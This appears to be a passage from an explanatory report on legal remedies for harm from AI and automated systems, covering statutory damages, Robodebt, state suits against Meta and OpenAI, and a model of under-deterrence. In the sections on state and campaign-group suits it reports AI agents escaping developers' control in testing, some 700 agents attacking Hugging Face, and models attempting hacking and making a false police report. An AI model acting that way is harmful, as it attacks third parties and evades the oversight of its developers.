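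The woman in the stalking case asked for a narrow order. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order required it to do almost nothing more, and she didn't need to prove that ChatGPT had already injured her. Few claimants can specify so precisely what would protect them.

Nine states, including Florida, are suing OpenAI on many of the same grounds as the families, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

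### Why does a fixed sum per violation help so much?

In an ordinary claim for damages, the claimant has to prove that the defendant broke the law, that the breach caused a loss, and how big the loss was. With *statutory damages*, the legislature sets an amount or a range for each violation, and the claimant recovers it without proving any financial loss.

A minimum award set by law can make a small claim worth a lawyer's time. If a company copies a $15 novel without paying, the author may have lost a dollar or two in royalties, and no lawyer would take the case for that sum. US copyright law lets the author instead claim between $750 and $30,000 for the work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A fixed minimum also makes the claims more alike, as does the $500 that Massachusetts sets for an unlawful lie detector test.

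*Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the largest sum. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. He then certified a class of copyright owners whose books were in two of the pirated collections.

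Anthropic agreed within weeks to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of the roughly 482,000 works on the final list. That figure is before lawyers' fees, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. Statutory damages for that many works would have been between roughly $360 million and $72 billion, so the settlement is about four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), less than two years after the authors sued.

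The Anthropic settlement shows that AI companies can be made to pay quickly, but it is weaker evidence about harm from AI systems than its size suggests. The claim that succeeded was about how Anthropic acquired books, and it would have been much the same if the company had never trained a model on them. The settlement does not cover claims over what Claude writes.

Many authors also got nothing. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated files. Many of these were duplicates, but the class also left out books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time, even though Anthropic had copied those books too.

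**Biometric privacy.** Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 bars companies from, for example, scanning someone's face without written consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The first case under the Act to reach a jury, in 2022, concerned truck drivers who had to scan their fingerprints to enter rail yards run by BNSF. After about an hour, the jury found 45,600 violations, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. No driver had to show a loss. The judge later held that a jury should decide the amount of damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

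Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit that users brought in 2015 over software that recognised their faces in photos and suggested whom to tag. It first offered $550 million, and added $100 million after the judge questioned whether that was enough. About 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each in 2022. Facebook also agreed to turn the feature off by default for class members and delete the stored face data of those who didn't opt back in.

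Facebook had used the same software to scan users' faces across the country, but a user in Chicago could collect $400 from the settlement while one a few miles away in Indiana got nothing. The users in Chicago had not suffered more, but Illinois had a law that let individuals sue for a fixed sum, and it's hard to think of another difference that could explain the result.

Plaintiffs awarded a fixed sum can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Clearview AI built a face recognition system from billions of photos taken from websites, and sold searches to police forces. People began suing in 2020. At $1,000 for each Illinois resident in its database, Clearview could have owed several billion dollars, but investors had valued the company at about $225 million. It was *judgment-proof*, meaning it could not pay the full damages for which it was liable.

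The lawyers therefore accepted a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million on that valuation. A judge approved the deal in March 2025. Class members, whose faces Clearview profits from searching, receive money only if the company goes public, is sold or pays out in some other way the settlement allows. Attorneys general from 22 states objected, partly because the settlement did not require Clearview to change its business.

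Fixed sums can also grow out of proportion to the harm. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that every scan was a separate violation, so a worker who clocked in by fingerprint twice a day could in theory claim for hundreds of scans a year. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery from a company that repeatedly collects the same data in the same way.

### How did Australians get their Robodebt money back?

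From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare. The system used a fixed rule, which someone could have worked out on paper, rather than machine learning. The harm came from applying the rule automatically to so many people.

Welfare payments in Australia depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The Robodebt system divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income would be A$26,000, so the system would count A$1,000 for every fortnight. It would then treat them as having hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, even though they had correctly reported earning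 nothing.

The government sent a demand for payment and left the person to prove it wrong, often with payslips from years earlier. People who could not find their payslips usually had to pay.

For several years the government acted as Galanter would have expected a repeat player to act. Some people appealed to a tribunal, which found in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those decisions. Since the tribunal did not publish them, other people could not rely on them, and the scheme continued. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero and said there was nothing left to decide.

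Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, won a second test case on behalf of Deanna Amato, whose alleged debt was under A$3,000. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful, and this time the court made a formal declaration. A private firm, Gordon Legal, had filed a class action a few days earlier. In May 2020 the government promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based on averaging.

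The class action settled that November, on the day the trial was due to start. In approving the settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, 2021). The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds and the cancelled debts. This came to less than A$300 a person and was mainly compensation for the time they had been without their money.

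Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter", but on the evidence then available he thought officials had more likely blundered than knowingly broken the law. A claim that officials had knowingly abused their power, called *misfeasance in public office*, could have justified much higher compensation.

Better evidence emerged after Labor took power in the 2022 election and set up the royal commission it had promised, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents. In July 2023, the commission reported that the department responsible for welfare policy had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism". The class action lawyers relied on what the inquiry had uncovered when they asked the court to reopen the settlement.

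In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. The compensation is more than four times what the first settlement added to the refunds, and averages a little over A$1,000 for each of about 450,000 people.

Each step depended on another. Legal aid got the declaration that Masterton could not, the class action turned a concession in one case into a settlement for everyone, and the inquiry served as discovery on a scale that no private law firm could have afforded. The later payment also came from ministers who could blame their opponents for the scheme, which must have made it easier to agree to, whereas people suing a company can't count on an election to replace its board.

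### What do the successful cases have in common?

The table compares these results with two suits over screening software. Sums are in US dollars unless marked otherwise, and the last column lists only changes that a court or settlement required.

| Claimants | Time from first suit | Result | Sum per person | Required change of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube | About 3½ years from the start of the coordinated proceeding | Verdict for the plaintiff, under appeal | $6 million | None |
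| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 15 months | Settlement | Secret | None disclosed |
| ChatGPT cases | Over a year so far | No verdict | None yet | None from the main proceeding |
| Authors in Bartz v. Anthropic | 23 months | Settlement | About $3,100 a work, before fees | Destroy pirated files |
| Facebook users in Illinois | 7 years to payment | Settlement | About $400 per claimant | Feature off by default, data deleted |
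| People in Clearview's database | 5 years to approval | Settlement | A share of a 23% stake | None |
| People charged under Robodebt | Just over a year to the promise of refunds, over 6 to the extra settlement | Refunds and two settlements | On average about A$2,000 refunded and A$1,300 in compensation, before some costs | Averaging declared unlawful and ended |
| Renters in the SafeRent case | About 2½ years | Settlement | A share of about $2.3 million | No unvalidated scores for voucher holders for five years |
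| Job applicants in Mobley v. Workday | Nearly 4 years so far | Undecided | None yet | None |

Three explanations seem plausible, and none covers all the cases.

The size of an injury explains who can find a lawyer better than it explains who gets paid. Lawyers took the suits over deaths because each claim could be worth millions, and Kaley's case justified almost eight weeks of trial. But the payments that reached the most people went to those with small losses, and the families suing OpenAI have received nothing yet. Serious injuries also usually have several possible causes, which gives the defendant more to argue about.

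Statutory damages explain the private settlements with large groups rather well. The comparison between Illinois and Indiana is the best evidence, because the company and the technology were the same. But statutory damages help only plaintiffs who can prove a violation. Authors who sued Meta in the same federal court as the *Bartz* plaintiffs relied on the same copyright statute, which allows awards of up to $150,000 a work. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge rejected their claim over training because they had not shown that Meta's model would harm the market for their books.

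Political attention clearly raised the payments in Australia's Robodebt case, but it doesn't explain the refunds well, because the government conceded that the scheme was unlawful in 2019 and promised repayment in 2020, two years before the inquiry opened. The lawsuits also created some of that attention. In the United States, Michigan's automated fraud system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of cheating on unemployment benefits between 2013 and 2015. The scandal was widely covered in the state, yet the main class action took seven years to reach a $20 million settlement.

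In the cases where large groups were paid, nobody had to work out what would have happened to each person without the system. Robodebt's victims wanted their money back, and the government had recorded the amount to the cent. Anthropic's downloaded files showed which books it had copied, and Facebook knew whose faces it had scanned. The amount owed then came from a statute or from financial records.

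Damages for job applicants are hard to calculate, because nobody can say who would otherwise have got the job, and federal age discrimination law doesn't set a sum for each unfair score. The SafeRent settlement paid renters even though nobody could be certain which of them would have got a flat, but it paid far less in total than the other settlements. Its most useful term is probably the restriction on scoring.

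This explanation comes from a handful of past cases that differ in too many ways to test it properly. The 2027 certification decision in *Mobley* will be a better test.

### How representative are these cases?

The sums that become public are a poor guide to what companies pay. The same four companies faced both Kaley's claims and the second trial in Los Angeles. Of the eight outcomes, two were public verdicts and six were settlements for undisclosed amounts, so a lawyer trying to value the next case can see only a quarter of the relevant results.

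It isn't obvious whether the undisclosed settlements would raise or lower the average. Snap and TikTok may have paid Kaley more than the jury would have ordered, to keep their executives off the witness stand, or much less, because she could not know that she would win. The defendants in the second trial had seen a jury award $6 million, which should have raised the amount they paid, but that verdict might still be overturned on appeal. Between them, the companies know all six settlement amounts, and some of the plaintiffs' firms know several, but a parent deciding whether to sue knows none.

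An average over famous cases will make the courts look more generous than they are. A list of lawsuits leaves out people who were harmed but never made a claim. It also tends to leave out suits that a judge dismissed early, since reporters and researchers are more likely to write about a billion-dollar settlement.

The only way to correct for this is to start from the people affected. That was possible for Robodebt because the government had a record of every debt it had raised and could write to people who had never complained. A comparable study of hiring software would draw a random sample of rejected applicants, identify which ones the software had wrongly ranked low, and count how many of those received any remedy.

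## Can governments and campaign groups sue on their behalf?

People who never make a claim can still benefit if someone sues on behalf of the public. In the United States, the person who sues is usually a state *attorney general*, the state's chief lawyer, who is elected in most states. Campaign groups can sometimes sue too, under narrower rules.

### What can an attorney general do that a private claimant can't?

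A state sues in its own name, so it doesn't need a court to certify a class. It also generally isn't bound by an arbitration clause in a chatbot's terms of service, because it never accepted those terms. In 2002 the US Supreme Court let a federal agency seek compensation for a worker who had signed an arbitration clause, because the agency itself had not agreed to arbitrate.

States mostly rely on consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Under these laws, a state generally has to show that the company's statements or conduct were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of most families' cases.

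An attorney general can also demand documents before suing, whereas private claimants may need some evidence before they can request more. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued less than seven weeks later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents (programs that act with little human direction) more than 80 times during testing. It had told the public about only 27 such incidents.

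Penalties can be large because a court multiplies a fixed sum by the number of violations. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company had called its platforms safe while exposing children to sexual exploitation. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million, as the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains. The state had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*.

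In August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were also a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a community shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million to help repair the harm and to make changes under court supervision for five years. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund* reports that Meta is challenging both decisions.

### How much did Meta agree to pay the other states?

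Several dozen states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. They alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A trial of four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Those states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Meta settled eight days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing.

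The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Only Florida and New Mexico are outside both agreements.

News reports give totals ranging from $12 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) lists the sums in the agreement.

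| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion |
| Settlement of separate claims over user data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.075 billion |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten further instalments, if rivals accept similar terms | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

Excluding legal costs, these totals match the states' figures of $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. Meta's figure of about $18 billion probably includes Texas.

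Meta pays the last $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become subject to similar limits on teenagers' use, whether through a settlement, a law or a voluntary scheme that an auditor certifies. The most profitable of them must also owe the states a comparable sum. If a state hasn't met these conditions after ten years, Meta keeps that state's share. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned how likely the extra payments were, since the other companies were not parties to the case. The states replied that they were suing those companies or seeking new laws. Only $12.2 billion is guaranteed, so that is the safer figure to use.

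That is about 6 per cent of what the four states wanted for themselves. But New Mexico's jury awarded less than a fifth of what that state requested, so the demand is a poor guide to what a jury would have ordered. A better comparison is by population. Meta guaranteed about $42 for each person living in the places that settled, while the New Mexico rulings come to about $440 a resident. Those rulings could still be overturned on appeal, a risk the states that settled no longer face.

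Meta can easily afford the payments. Each guaranteed instalment of $1.17 billion is less than Meta earned from advertising every two days, on average, in the second quarter of 2026. The states must also classify at least half the money as restitution, which US companies can usually deduct from their taxable income, unlike a fine. The deduction could save Meta about $1.3 billion at the federal tax rate of 21 per cent.

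### What does the Meta settlement change for teenagers?

The agreement requires Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram treat users under 18:

- It must limit them to two hours a day across both apps and lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent relaxes the limits.
- It must silence notifications overnight and during school hours.
- It must hide like counts by default and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
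- It must offer a feed in date order that isn't personalised.
- It must check users' ages to a set standard. If it uses a commercially available method, for example, that method may mistake no more than 3 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults.

If its rivals accept similar limits, Meta must cut the daily allowance to one hour per app and extend the night-time block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

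The limits have some large gaps. Videos of at least 22 minutes and messaging don't count towards the two hours, and the first set of time limits lasts only five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that infinite scroll stays. An independent auditor can access Meta's data and staff, but its recommendations don't bind the company, and the public will probably see only summaries of its reports. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the national deal also lacks his state's ban on romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

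**The money goes to state governments.** They may spend it on things such as crisis lines, after-school programmes and grants to schools. In California, the legislature and governor will decide how to use much of the state's $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state's attorney general controls $100 million for grants and "consumer relief", some of which could reach individuals. But a teenager who developed an eating disorder while using Instagram has no right to a payment, just as sick smokers had none under the tobacco settlement.

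**Private claims continue.** The states' settlement with Meta doesn't release claims by individuals or school districts, so the suits that followed K.G.M.'s can go ahead. But it does little to help those claimants, because it sets no legal standard of care and they generally can't enforce it or use it as evidence. If the states had won at trial, individual claimants might have been able to hold Meta to some of the jury's findings. Settling in the second week of trial removed that risk for Meta and ended the public testimony.

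Injured teenagers also had no say in the settlement. Gonzalez Rogers received the documents at 6 a.m. on 26 August and approved them later that day, declining to prolong the case "for a tweak". Members of a class action would normally have had weeks or months to object or opt out.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to join. He called the payments "peanuts" and a slap on the wrist for a company that would "pay more to lawyers than to the states", the Orlando Weekly reports. Florida is taking its own case to trial.

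Meta (2026) presents the agreement as a new industry standard that builds on protections it already offered. It argues that TikTok and YouTube should adopt the same rules because teenagers move between dozens of apps. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. Meta would owe about $5 billion more if its rivals agreed, so either equal rules are worth that much to Meta or it doesn't expect its rivals to agree.

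Other critics think the settlement goes too far. Age checks apply to adults as well as children and may threaten their privacy. Calvert also reports the objection that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A settlement can therefore include rules that a legislature could not pass, which is useful to the states but means they can be accused of making policy without a vote.

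### What are the states accusing OpenAI of?

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence, fosters addiction and collects children's data without proper parental oversight, and that OpenAI falsely assures users that ChatGPT is safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and claims of negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, changes to the defendants' conduct, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to WLRN (2026).

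On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They mainly allege deception. Bernard and Hendrix describe the central charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and features that mimic human emotion to keep people talking. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa adds one about the testing of autonomous agents.

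In the families' cases, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT did not cause the deaths and that users broke its terms. Neither argument is a strong defense against a charge of deception. A stronger defense would be that OpenAI's safety claims were accurate, or too vague to mislead anyone.

California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI is about the company's own testing. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It wants a court to order safer practices, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the violations.

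OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies' failures are a weak defence, though they may persuade a judge that no lab yet knows how to prevent such incidents.

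Few individuals could have brought California's case, because the hack had cost most of them nothing. The penalty is hard to predict because it depends on what the court counts as a violation. At $2,500 per violation, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000. If the court counted one misleading statement to each of 10 million users, the penalty would be $25 billion. In California's case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted misleading materials such as brochures and imposed about $302 million.

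The public nuisance claim is also uncertain. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid award in 2021, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful drug. California courts have read nuisance law more broadly. OpenAI's agents also allegedly attacked someone else's computers, which looks more like a traditional nuisance than selling a product does.

The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry may end without a case. Even if the commission finds deception, it usually can't fine a company for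 a first breach of the general consumer protection law it enforces, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the power the commission had relied on most to recover consumers' money.

### Can campaign groups sue when officials don't?

On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when it sued Meta. The groups are asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are not seeking damages.

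They are suing under the same Unfair Competition Law as California, but with fewer powers. Until 2004, anyone could use the law to sue on the public's behalf. After some lawyers abused this to extract settlements from small businesses, voters restricted private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Private claimants can obtain a court order to stop the practice and recover money the company took from them, but they can't obtain damages or civil penalties.

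The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss as grounds to sue for a doctors' association whose staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view in 2024, so the groups have a better chance in state court than in federal court.

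They must then prove that the companies are breaking the law now. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. That forecast doesn't show that anything Anthropic does today is unlawful. The complaint's examples of past conduct are more useful, and include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. But the examples that open the complaint concern models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the groups want an order against all five companies.

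The scope of that order may be the biggest obstacle. New York's highest court refused to close a cement plant when its neighbours sued, and California judges can decline a case that would require them to set complex economic policy. An order to isolate models better during tests seems much more realistic than an order to halt new models. The NAACP's suit against xAI is easier for a judge to handle because the Clean Air Act specifies who needs a permit and what controls the permit must require.

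### Which victims do public suits leave out?

Attorneys general answer to voters, and they can choose defendants that voters recognise. The suits against Meta and OpenAI concern children, suicide, violence and runaway agents. Job applicants whom software wrongly ranked low are less likely to get an official's attention, partly because they don't know to complain. In one exception, Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million in 2025 from Earnest, a student lender, over software that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

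People harmed by state agencies have an additional problem, because the attorney general's office normally defends those agencies in court. The people whom Michigan's automated system wrongly accused of fraud had little reason to expect the state's lawyers to sue on their behalf. Enforcement can also end when an election changes the government, as the federal retreat from disparate-impact cases shows.

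Officials who want to sue may lack the money. Meta's $75 million towards the states' costs gives a rough idea of what a case on that scale costs, and few offices could spend that much alone. States can ease this problem by sharing the work. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October use the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. OpenAI therefore faces one legal team with a reason to invest in all eight cases, much as it would in a class action.

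When a state hires outside lawyers, it faces some of the same problems that arise in private suits. If the lawyers work for a share of the recovery, as the tobacco lawyers did, they gain more from a large penalty than from making a chatbot safer. They may also influence which companies the state sues. An attorney general who keeps control of the case can resist this, but a small office that depends on the lawyers' money and expertise may find it difficult.

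### Why do AI bills divide over private lawsuits?

Lawmakers could help the people whom officials overlook by giving them the right to sue for themselves (a private right of action), but they often disagree about whether to do so. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, ruled out private suits. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* explains that New York's law on AI companions lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day but doesn't expressly let users sue. Of two laws California passed in 2025, one lets injured users of companion chatbots claim at least $1,000 per violation, while the other, on the most advanced AI models, lets only the attorney general seek penalties. In Washington State, a privacy bill failed in 2020 and again in 2021, largely because lawmakers could not agree on private suits.

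Supporters of private lawsuits argue that a law does little if only one busy office can enforce it. A company can guess which violations will interest an official and ignore the others. Private claimants don't need an official's approval to sue, and they can keep a case going after an election.

Business groups reply that private suits benefit lawyers more than victims. An official can overlook a technical breach by a small company or give it time to fix the problem, while a lawyer who earns a fee from each case has a strong incentive to sue. Fixed penalties can also far exceed the harm, as Illinois accepted when it limited awards under its biometric privacy law in 2024. And if many courts interpret a new statute at once, companies may get conflicting answers about what it requires.

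The cases over Facebook's face recognition allow an unusually direct comparison between suits by users and suits by a state. The company settled with Illinois users for $650 million, or about $51 per resident. Texas has had a similar law since at least 2009, but only its attorney general can enforce it, and the state first sued under it in 2022. The company settled that case for $1.4 billion in 2024, or about $45 per resident. The amounts per resident were similar, but Illinois users sued seven years earlier and were paid directly, while in Texas the money went to the state. The Texas attorney general may also have found it easier to get a large settlement because Facebook had already paid in Illinois.

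Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that advises companies, warns that when an AI law bars private suits, claimants may still try to sue under an older law that allows them, by arguing that a breach of the AI law is also a deceptive practice. Maine's chatbot law may make this argument easier because it calls a breach an unfair trade practice.

These claimants can't collect the penalties available to the state, though, and may have lost nothing that a court can repay. In 2016 a federal judge in California rejected a shopper's claim over misleading discounts at the department store Kohl's because none of her proposed ways of calculating a refund worked. Someone who relied on false safety claims about a free chatbot could have the same problem because they paid nothing for it.

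## Does weak enforcement lead deployers to spend less on safety?

If a hiring vendor never has to compensate the applicants it wrongly ranks low, ranking them correctly doesn't save it any damages. The vendor may want accurate software for other reasons, but the threat of a lawsuit gives it little additional incentive. Economists call it *under-deterrence* when a company spends too little on safety because other people bear part of the cost of the harm it causes.

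### How much would a deployer spend?

In the standard model, a deployer chooses its safety spending, *s*, to minimize *s* + *qH*(*s*). *H*(*s*) is the harm it expects to cause, which falls as *s* rises, and *q* is the share of that harm it expects to pay for. If *q* is 1, the deployer bears the full cost of the harm, so the spending that minimizes its own costs also minimizes the total cost to society.

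Suppose that H(s) = 100e^(−s/10), in millions of dollars. A company that spends nothing on safety does $100 million of harm, and each $10 million it spends removes about 63 per cent of the harm that remains. It stops spending when another dollar would save it only a dollar in damages, which happens when 10qe^(−s/10) = 1. It therefore spends s = 10 ln(10q), which leaves harm of 10/q million dollars. If *q* is 0.1 or less, the company spends nothing, because even the first dollar wouldn't pay for itself.

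| Share of harm paid (*q*) | Safety spending | Harm | Damages the company pays | Company's total cost | Safety spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 10 | 10 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 0.5 | 16.1 | 20 | 10 | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 50 | 10 | 16.9 | 56.9 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 2.0 | 100.0 |

A company that pays for a fifth of the harm it causes spends $16.1 million less on safety than one that pays for all of it, and causes $40 million more harm. Both pay $10 million in damages. The two amounts are exactly equal because of the curve chosen here, but in general an outsider can't judge how safe a company is from what it pays in court.

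The company can also spend money on reducing *q*, the share of harm it pays for. When *q* is 0.2, it would pay up to $6.9 million for an arbitration clause or a legal strategy that halved *q*. It would then stop spending on safety, and the harm would double.

The calculation so far assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated spending $23.0 million on safety as reasonable care, a company would compare that sum with the cost of being careless, which is its lower safety spending plus $10 million in damages. Carelessness becomes cheaper when *q* falls below about 0.37. Somewhat weak enforcement therefore wouldn't reduce safety spending under negligence, but a company whose *q* dropped from 0.40 to 0.35 would cut its spending from $23.0 million to $12.5 million. Real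 courts don't know the right level of care so precisely, so the threshold would be less sharp in practice.

### Could courts make up for the people who never sue?

If a company pays for only one-fifth of the harm it does, a court could multiply the damages by five, or by 1/*q* in general. The company would then expect to pay for all of the harm and would again spend $23.0 million on safety. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when a company has a significant chance of escaping liability. Under US law, punitive damages instead depend mainly on how badly the defendant behaved.

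The Constitution also limits the multiplier. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *State Farm Mut. Automobile Ins. Co. v. Campbell* (2003), State Farm had refused to settle a claim against Curtis Campbell for his $50,000 policy limit and had altered records about the accident. A Utah jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages, in addition to compensation that was later reduced to $1 million. Utah's highest court justified the punitive award partly by reasoning that State Farm would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases.

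The justices replied that this argument "had little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells". They added that few punitive awards much more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. When compensatory damages are already substantial, punitive damages may be limited to the same amount. Utah's court later reduced the punitive award to about $9 million.

A nine-to-one ratio makes the total award ten times the victim's loss. The company would then pay for all the harm it does if *q* is 0.1. If *q* is 0.02, the share it pays would rise only to 0.2, so the company in the example would spend $6.9 million on safety and still do $50 million of harm.

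Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) made the multiplier harder to justify. A lawyer for the widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker, had asked the jury to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon. The jury awarded her $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. By 5 votes to 4, the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, because the company can't defend itself against claims nobody has brought. A jury may consider those injuries only in judging how reprehensible the company's conduct was. A multiplier of 1/*q* charges the company for injuries to people outside the case. The Los Angeles jury that multiplied a smoker's award by 28,000 had used much the same arithmetic.

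Courts have more freedom to award punitive damages that are high relative to compensation when the loss is small and easy to conceal. In the Seventh Circuit's *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.* (2003), a Chicago motel refused to pay $500 to have every room sprayed for bedbugs. Its staff told guests that the insects were ticks and rented out rooms marked as untreated. Two guests received $5,000 each in compensation and $186,000 each in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to 1.

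Judge Posner upheld the awards. He reasoned that a wrongdoer caught half the time should pay twice as much when caught, and that a lower cap might have left the guests unable to find a lawyer. He also thought the motel's owner was fighting a small case so hard because it was "investing in developing a reputation intended to deter plaintiffs", which in the model is spending to reduce *q*.

People suing an AI deployer could cite *Mathias* if the deployer had knowingly hidden from thousands of people a fault it could have fixed cheaply. A deployer that was merely careless would usually owe no punitive damages, no matter how many of its victims never sued. A judge would also need an estimate of *q*, which a single trial rarely produces.

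### What share of harm do companies pay for?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can start with injuries instead of lawsuits. For the Harvard Medical Practice Study, reviewers read the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 and identified those injured by negligence. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) then matched the patients with malpractice claims across the state. Of the 280 patients injured by negligence, eight had filed claims. Weighting the sample to represent the state gave an estimated claim rate of 1.5 per cent, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2 per cent.

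New York had one malpractice claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries. This ratio overstates how often negligently injured patients filed claims, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose records did not show a negligent injury.

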